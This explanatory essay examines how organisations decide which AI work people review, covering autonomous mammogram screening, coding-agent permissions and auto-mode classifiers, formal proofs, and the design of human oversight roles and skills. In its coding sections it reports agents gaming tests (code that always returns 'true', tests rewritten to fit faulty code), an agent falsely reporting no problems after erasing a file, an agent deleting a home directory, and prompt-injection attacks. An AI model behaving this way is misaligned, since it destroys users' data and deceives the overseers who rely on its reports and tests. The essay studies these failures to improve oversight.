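In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, the certification that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first such clearance. The mark covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must still read every exam that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the AI, and some forbid it. Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt it "tomorrow".

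PRAIM, the main study behind Vara's certificate, compared two ways of double reading and left no exams unread. It covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 17.6% more cancers with AI support. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups weren't randomly assigned, and MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. AITIC did test leaving exams unread, but with Transpara, a different company's product. A programme that wants to use Vara's certificate should therefore ask for results from Vara's own software on exams that it would leave unread.

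Vara pairs the AI with a monitoring system that tracks changes in equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recalls at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want continuous surveillance and automated checks of image quality before any programme adopts their design. Such monitoring could detect a faulty machine quickly, but it would take much longer to show that the AI had started missing more cancers, because the women affected get normal results and at first have no reason to return. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices, but only from August 2028, according to The Next Web.

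The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not objected to autonomous diagnosis in principle, and in 2018 it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. For mammograms, however, "triage" in the United States can simply mean moving suspicious exams up the radiologist's list, as the software described in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) does. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. It cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

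Existing rules could also make it harder for radiologists to leave some mammograms to AI. The federal standards in eCFR's *Quality standards* generally require a physician who interprets mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. If AI cleared 63.6% of exams, as in Córdoba, a radiologist would need a caseload of about 2,640 over those two years to still read 960.

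## How do software teams decide which AI work to review?

A software team can check a coding agent's work at five points, whereas a screening programme makes the same decision about every mammogram. A coding agent is a program that writes code, edits files and runs commands. Suppose the home insurer wants its software to pay food claims without review, up to a total of $500 per household per storm, and a developer asks an agent to make the change.

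| Point of control | What the developer decides | A mistake she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | What the agent should build and what it may touch | She writes "per claim" where the insurer meant "per household" |
| Approving actions | Whether the agent may run a command or change a file | A routine-looking command starts a script that deletes files |
| Reading changes | Whether the new code is sound | The code reads well but mishandles a rare case |
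| Judging test results | Whether the tests passed and covered the right things | The agent wrote the tests from the same wrong instruction |
| Watching the released product | Whether to keep the new version or withdraw it | Customers don't complain about being overpaid |

Software teams used to check code mainly by reading the changes. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Agents have removed that speed advantage. Osmani says the right response depends on the team, because a solo developer with no users has different problems from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

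### From approving actions to setting permissions

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this default was safe but prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users switched the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

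That is plausible, but the comparison is between different people as well as different amounts of experience. Everyone in the approval data signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. The interruptions are also hard to interpret, because someone who approves every step can refuse at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. When Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. The study didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught.

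Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step impractical, so people may be supervising least where mistakes are hardest to see. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, although Claude made that judgment and Anthropic couldn't see what its customers' systems did afterwards.

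In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with *auto mode* for most subscribers. A separate automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made the change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they did object when asked about larger decisions, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

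Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and missed 110.

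The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan had to assume a decline like this to simulate a tiring reviewer, but this study measured one. Some of the decline may be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the dangerous ones. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten included a block, which suggests that auto mode doesn't stop work constantly.

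Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports comparable figures for its own automatic reviewer. *Sandboxes*, which restrict what a command can reach, and lists of permitted commands already cover many actions, so the reviewer checks only the rest. It blocks around 4% of those, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through.

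In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a normal part of running the tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

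### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Permissions determine what an agent may do, but a team must also decide which finished work someone should read. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others took it to mean light oversight.

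The engineers were most willing to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or unimportant, such as code they would soon throw away. One praised Claude for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". These criteria fit the break-even rule for checking letters, since easy checks lower *c* and throwaway code lowers *L*. They also delegated tasks that bored them. Boredom is a weaker reason to delegate, because a dull task can be risky and people are unlikely to check it enthusiastically. The engineers usually kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on knowing the organisation.

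Engineers disagreed about whether to delegate work outside their expertise. Some did so because it saved the most time. Others delegated only work they knew well, so they could tell if the agent had gone wrong. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest and only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. This supports delegating only familiar work when mistakes could do serious harm. For a small internal chart, saving time may matter more than being able to judge the code.

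The survey is old for this technology, and its respondents build the product. Anthropic's later usage data suggest that the boundary moved quickly. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

### What goes wrong with files

Developers use the term "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") for letting an agent act without asking. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's entire home directory, which "~" also stands for. Another erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred.

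Failures of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request; at least six reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The experiment with approval screens suggested that people judge requests better when they can see the consequences.

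These numbers don't show how often agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues searched bug reports, social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws, so they found only cases that somebody had noticed and published. They would need to know how many sessions took place, including those where nothing went wrong, and how many ended in harm, reported or not, to calculate a failure rate. Only 158 of the 290 cases involve confirmed harm. Another 49 are attacks that someone demonstrated, and 83 are weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

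Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, but this doesn't show whether it is more dangerous than approving by hand, because that depends on how often people use it. The share would be alarming if they used it in 5% of all sessions, but might be reassuring if they used it in half. Similarly, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot don't mean that Claude Code is riskier, since the products may differ in how many people use them, what work they use them for, and where they complain.

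The collection of reports is better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. Instructions to the agent were unreliable, and blocking particular commands often failed because an agent can delete a file in many ways. Among reports that discussed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, though people probably report serious losses more often than minor ones.

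Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. The leak of a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent reads sensitive files. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, so the user would have had to catch it in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

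YoloFS replaces many decisions about commands with one decision about their results, which is easier to make well. But a user who accepts a long list of changes without reading it gains little from having them held in a temporary area. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't undo an email or a payment.

### Tests, and a team that stopped reading code

A test runs the program on an example and compares the result with an answer someone specified. The insurer's developer could test that the software pays a $400 claim and sends a $600 claim to an officer. The computer can repeat thousands of these tests after every change, which no human reviewer could do. But tests cover only the examples someone thought of, and an agent that misunderstood the task will repeat the misunderstanding in the tests it writes.

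A three-person team at StrongDM, an American company, has relied on automated checks since July 2025. The team's rules, which McCarthy (2026) sets out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy, a team member, says the idea began as a hunch. In late 2024 the team noticed that newer models tended to improve a program over long tasks, whereas earlier models had accumulated errors until it collapsed. The team reasoned that if agents could do the work, people should stop doing it.

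Ordinary tests weren't enough because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true", which passed narrow tests without doing the job. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. So the team moved to *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user is trying to do, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. An AI model judged what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs.

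Hiding the scenarios is a good way to stop agents from writing code only to pass the test. It doesn't help if the scenarios leave something out, or if the imitation of Slack differs from the real Slack. A high average score can also obscure a rare but serious failure, which matters because StrongDM's team was building software that manages who has access to which services.

Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by its demonstrations. But in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. He also questions the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month, and that money could pay for a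 lot of human code review.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that nobody reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica used for testing, which makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person. This slightly understates people's role. StrongDM says they still define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter, so their judgment has moved to the first point of control. We would need data to tell whether that is enough, but McCarthy gives no figures for the faults that reached customers or for those that comparable reviewed code would have produced.

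### Releasing to a few customers first

Teams can also catch mistakes after release. In a *staged release*, a small share of customers gets the new version first, and the team compares their results with everyone else's. If something looks wrong, the team returns to the old version, which is called a *rollback*. This limits the harm from code that nobody read, provided the team can detect the problem and undo it.

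Suppose a storm brings the insurer 5,000 food claims, and the new software pays 1% of claims wrongly. If it handles 50 claims at first, there is about a 40% chance that it will pay at least one wrongly (1 − 0.99^50). If it handles 500, the chance exceeds 99%. The computer can count crashes and slow pages without help, but an officer has to compare a payment with the policy to recognise an overpayment. Auditing a sample of the new version's payments would therefore help the insurer more than counting crashes. If the audit found overpayments, rolling back the software would prevent more of them but wouldn't recover the money already paid.

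Developers can also miss a fault that is obvious to customers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, describes a bug on the opening page of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Every time a paying customer visited and started typing, the page would finish loading about a second later and erase the text. The newsletter complained that nobody at Anthropic, where AI wrote around 80% of the code, had tried the page. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the faulty code, but one person using the page for a minute would probably have found the bug.

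When customers find the faults, the team ends up doing the checking after release. Scientific American reports on studies in which developers who used AI released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. A team that counts only the hours it saves on review will miss that later work.

### What a proof leaves open

Tests check examples, whereas a *formal proof* can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent must then try again. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

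Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested programs could not crash on any input up to a certain size. It also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), which puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. People don't need to read the proofs because the checker has verified them.

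People do need to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. If a company uses a library in a way that none of the test programs does, the proof may not apply. The proof also depends on the model matching the real machine.

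A program can also run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. For example, a claims program could be proven never to crash and still pay every customer nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

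Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He observes that confirming a bug report is easy, but judging whether the definitions behind a proof are right is much harder. For some parts of a program, such as the layout of a screen, he doubts that anyone could fully define "correct". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) similarly argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes getting the specifications and assumptions right. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their argument doesn't depend on their authority, because a proof can't be more relevant than the statement it proves.

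The developer in the earlier example wrote "per claim" instead of "per household" in the instructions. An agent could build the software, pass every test and prove that it never pays more than $500 on a claim without review. A customer could then file four claims for $450 after one storm and receive $1,800 before anyone reviewed them. The proof would be valid, and checking the code against the developer's instructions would not have exposed the mistake either.

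Checking a specification is usually less work than checking everything built from it, but it still takes time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that using Claude to prove results about a full cryptographic protocol could require people to audit a thousand lines of formal statements. The team had Claude display each statement beside the English sentence it was supposed to express, which made the review much easier. The insurer could do the same and show the English version to a claims officer, who would know that the limit applies to a household even if she can't read code.

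## How do roles, authority and training have to change?

The claims officer in the food-spoilage example helps set the rule for paying claims unread, handles the exceptions, audits the paid claims and can suspend the rule. Giving one person all four jobs can work in a small office. A larger insurer should decide who has the authority to do each one, because the jobs need different information and the people doing them can have conflicting interests.

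| Job | Authority | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptance threshold | Choose which claims the insurer pays unread and what error rate it tolerates | A few hours a month, and more after a software update or new policy | Audit results for each kind of claim, and the cost of each kind of mistake |
| Handling escalated claims | Overrule the software without asking permission, and ask customers for more evidence | Enough for the hardest claims, with no hourly quota | The original records, the reason for the escalation, and anything the software has told the customer |
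| Auditing paid claims | Draw a random sample and report to someone who didn't set the threshold | Fixed hours that a busy queue can't take away | The same records, without the software's answer at first |
| Stopping the system | Suspend automatic payment at once, for one kind of claim or for all | Someone on duty whenever the software is making payments | Current error counts, the limits for stopping, and a plan for the claims that will pile up |

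The person who sets the threshold shouldn't also audit it. A head of claims who has promised the board that software will pay three-quarters of claims has a reason to judge doubtful payments leniently. A two-person office can't separate the jobs completely, but it can ask someone from another branch to check its sample.

More people should be allowed to stop the system than to restart it. If an officer suspends the rule for a day without good reason, ninety claims return to the queue and take six hours to read. If she waits for permission while a faulty rule pays ninety bad claims of $250 each, the insurer loses $22,500. So anyone who handles or audits claims should be allowed to stop automatic payments. Restarting them should require a new audit and the agreement of whoever set the threshold.

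An officer with authority and information may still do the job badly. According to Sterz and colleagues, cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her attention, and the intention to do the job properly. Tiredness can weaken her attention, and a bonus for speed can weaken her intention to look for problems.

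### A claims officer's job, before and after

Using the invented figures from the first example, the officer's job description might change like this:

| | Checking every claim | Deciding when to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Reads 120 summaries at four minutes each | Handles thirty escalated claims at ten minutes each and audits ten paid ones |
| Authority | Approves or refuses each payment | Overrules the software on any claim, suspends automatic payment, and proposes changes to the threshold |
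| Information | The software's summary, with the records behind it | The records first, then the software's recommendation, plus monthly error rates for each kind of claim |
| Measure of performance | Claims closed per hour | Right recommendations accepted and wrong ones rejected |
| Training | Policy wording and how to use the software | Policy wording, claims handled without the software, past errors, and how to interpret a sample |

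The escalated claims take five hours, and the audits, at six minutes each, take another hour. The officer needs the remaining two hours for busy mornings, discussing errors with whoever sets the threshold, and teaching junior staff, even though the insurer may want to fill that time with more claims.

### What people do when they are told to oversee an AI

People given a new role may keep doing their old one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check whether an AI model had correctly graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They knew their task was to oversee the AI, but most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like the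 exams they used to grade.

After discussing the task, participants preferred to focus on unusual answers, extreme marks and students close to failing. The kind of error they looked for also affected how they felt. One participant looked for marks the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience.

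The participants then designed their own screens. Some left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to grade everything again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. An insurer's claims officers may likewise read all 120 claims if each has an "approve" button beside it, even if their job description tells them not to. Faas and colleagues studied what participants did, felt and wanted, but didn't measure how many errors they caught, so we don't know whether the new screens would improve accuracy.

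A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they did this work as part of a real job. The tutors read anonymous chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five chats a week. A researcher attended their twelve weekly meetings, and the research team held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The researchers introduced six changes in week nine.

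Both studies use SMART, a model of work design based on five characteristics of good work. The 2025 study divides these into twelve factors that designers should consider, such as variety, feedback and contact with colleagues.

| Characteristic | What it covers | An idea from the 2025 workshops | What the tutors reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a worthwhile purpose | Show borderline cases in which a student might fail unfairly | Repetitive work that felt "like a chore" |
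| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and getting feedback | Show how certain the AI is on each type of exercise | Doubt about whether their feedback changed anything |
| Autonomous | Choice over when and how to work | Let people sort and group the answers | Enough freedom |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | Let people share odd answers with colleagues | Little connection with students |
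| Tolerable | A manageable load and no conflict between roles | Remove the button for accepting each grade | A manageable load, but doubt about whether it was worth the effort |

The new features let tutors filter the chats, save them for later, share them with each other and send messages to students. Tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the team used that feedback to update the AI assistant once. Tutors most valued filtering and sharing the chats. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors. Ratings of contact with other people stayed the same or fell for seven, perhaps because sharing chats made tutors notice how little contact they had.

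The tutors still didn't know whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen couldn't solve this. The assistant had changed only once in response to their feedback, and nobody had decided how it should behave. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one chat and its opposite a problem in another. Someone has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. At the insurer, whoever sets the threshold should also do this, because two officers can't audit claims consistently if nobody has decided whether the policy covers food in a garage freezer.

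Eight tutors are too few to show how common these experiences are, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during the term may have affected their ratings. The complaint about invisible results is still useful, because an employer can check whether its own overseers learn what happened after they intervened.

### MIT's advice on interfaces, workload and learning

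Armstrong and Shah advise employers to test the screens their staff use by measuring mental workload and *situational awareness*, meaning whether people understand what is happening and why. Two established methods are SAGAT, which tests what people know about a situation, and NASA-TLX, which asks them to rate the demands of a task. The insurer could pause a simulated morning, ask an officer which claims are waiting and why, and then have her rate the effort. It should use both measures, because a screen that hides the conflicting records might feel easier to use but leave her knowing less.

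They also recommend designing AI tools so that people learn from them instead of just passing work to them, but they don't describe a tested way to do this. One financial organisation worried that its teams collaborated less after they began to use generative AI. Asking a colleague takes time, but it lets junior staff hear how an expert thinks. If an AI system answers all their questions, the employer may have to schedule conversations that used to happen without planning.

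Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks, like those in airport security, to keep people attentive. They also want institutions to train more experts in fields such as medicine and computer science, because someone has to interpret and test what AI produces. Employers should treat this advice as ideas to test.

### When targets discourage escalation

An officer with the right to escalate claims may have good reasons not to use it. Suppose she can approve a claim in one minute, but escalating one takes eight because she has to explain what looks wrong. If her target is 30 claims an hour, she can escalate at most four, since four escalations and 26 approvals take 58 minutes. If six of the 30 deserve escalation, she has to approve two of them or miss her target. Her manager sees a low escalation rate and may conclude that the software is working well.

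Managers should therefore count an escalation as finished work and allow time for it, even if the specialist finds nothing wrong. But paying officers for each error they find would give them a reason to dispute sound claims. A safer approach is to measure both how often officers accept correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones, using audited claims and a few planted errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, a second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,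 and a third saw recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to favour men over women and Germans over Italians. Having a human make the final decision didn't prevent the discrimination.

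Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a task or repaid more of a loan. Following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did, and nobody lost money for discriminating. The setup resembles a company that asks its staff to be fair but pays them for results. Pay can't fully explain their choices, though, because even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

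The evidence about company interests comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and the experiment didn't vary what the employer wanted. But it would be unwise to assume that staff will defend a customer or job applicant against their company unless the company has told them to.

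Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing both, including data on each person's possible biases. The insurer's guidance should make clear that an officer must overrule a wrong refusal even though doing so costs the company money.

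### Does skill fade?

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can undermine the people who supervise it. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. They also expect operators to take over when something unusual happens. This requires more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the practice that maintained that skill. The most successful systems may need the most investment in training because people rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the work by hand, and that later supervisors won't have those skills.

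The claims officer, for example, may get worse at spotting strange receipts if software pays the ordinary claims, and her successor may never learn how.

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce professionals' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

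The doctors may have become less skilled, but the patients may also have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. It adds that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

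A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
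|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors performed better while they used AI, but it isn't clear that they learned anything from it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each procedure. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed, which makes their results less certain.

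The result for experienced doctors is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. Its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI also hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. The two studies are weak evidence that skill fades within months, and they don't show what happens after ten years.

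Professionals report losing skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinical staff describe becoming less sharp at planning treatment by hand and checking its quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Such reports can overstate or understate the loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that people may not notice their own decline and often play it down, so employers should test how well people work without AI instead of asking them.

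The evidence about beginners is more worrying. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They would need to read and debug code to supervise a coding agent. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that reports several studies in which people did better while they had generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost it.

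### Three ways of working with AI

How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had to use interview notes and business data to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment, and write a memo to its chief executive. They could use GPT-4 however they liked, and the researchers analysed nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it.

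| Way of working | Share | What they did | Result | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with the AI throughout, questioning and refining its answers | Persuasive memos, but less accurate than centaurs | Learned to use AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Controlled the analysis and used the AI for particular tasks | The most accurate recommendations, with persuasive memos | Deepened their business knowledge |
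| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over nearly everything and changed little | Less persuasive memos, and less accurate than centaurs | Gained neither kind of skill |

Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer. So a long conversation with an AI isn't the same as an independent check. Candelon and colleagues also point out that records of accepted outputs don't show whether a consultant accepted the first draft or spent an hour improving it.

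The consultants chose how to work, so the study can't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Better analysts may have needed less help. Only about 34 people were centaurs. The conclusions about skill concern a single task and, as Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI*, draw partly on follow-up interviews. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap in accuracy, but people who hand over the whole task would still get little practice.

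An officer who lets software pay routine claims she hasn't read differs from the self-automators because her employer has chosen those claims in advance, knows their error rate and audits them. The self-automators handed over an important and unfamiliar decision without any such evidence. Candelon and colleagues would reserve full automation for routine work where mistakes matter little and nobody needs to develop the skill. Employers with junior staff can easily forget this last condition.

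### Keeping skill and passing it on

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, calls restoring some practice the most straightforward response in principle when people lose a skill they once had. Audits can provide that practice in time the insurer already pays for. If the officer decides each audited claim before seeing the software's answer, ten audits a day give about fifty unaided decisions a week.

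But a random sample of paid claims contains mostly easy ones, so the officer should also decide a few escalated claims each week before she opens the software's recommendation. The insurer can compare her unaided decisions from one quarter to the next and give her more practice if they get worse. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy gives doctors similar advice in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), which recommends monitoring measures such as adenoma detection before, during and after AI is introduced.

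Another approach is to have the AI give guidance instead of answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which this prevented people's later performance from falling. That research hasn't shown that they end up performing better than people who learned without AI.

Rotating officers between escalated claims, audits and work without AI would give them more variety, and an officer who had audited paid claims would know which errors the escalation rule misses. But people need time to settle into each job and may get out of practice with specialised cases. None of the studies of tutors, doctors or consultants tested rotation, so an insurer should try it with one team first and compare the results.

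Junior staff need something different, because they can't maintain a skill they have never had. Mori and colleagues' curriculum requires basic competence in endoscopy before doctors use AI, and 93% of the experts who voted agreed. That requirement rests on expert opinion, and the curriculum doesn't recommend whether trainees should be introduced to AI at the start of training or later, because there is too little evidence. In claims work, it seems sensible for new officers to handle a few hundred ordinary claims by hand, even though the software could pay them faster. The insurer should count that time as a training cost.

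The new officer then needs to learn how the software fails. She would learn this slowly from ordinary work, because if 1% of paid claims are wrong, someone who audits ten a day will see an error about once every two weeks. The insurer could instead show her fifty past errors in a week, mixed with sound claims so that she doesn't learn to reject everything. It should then test her on errors she hasn't seen, in case she has only memorised the old ones. Walsh reports similar advice from the consultant study's researchers, who suggest letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on the results.

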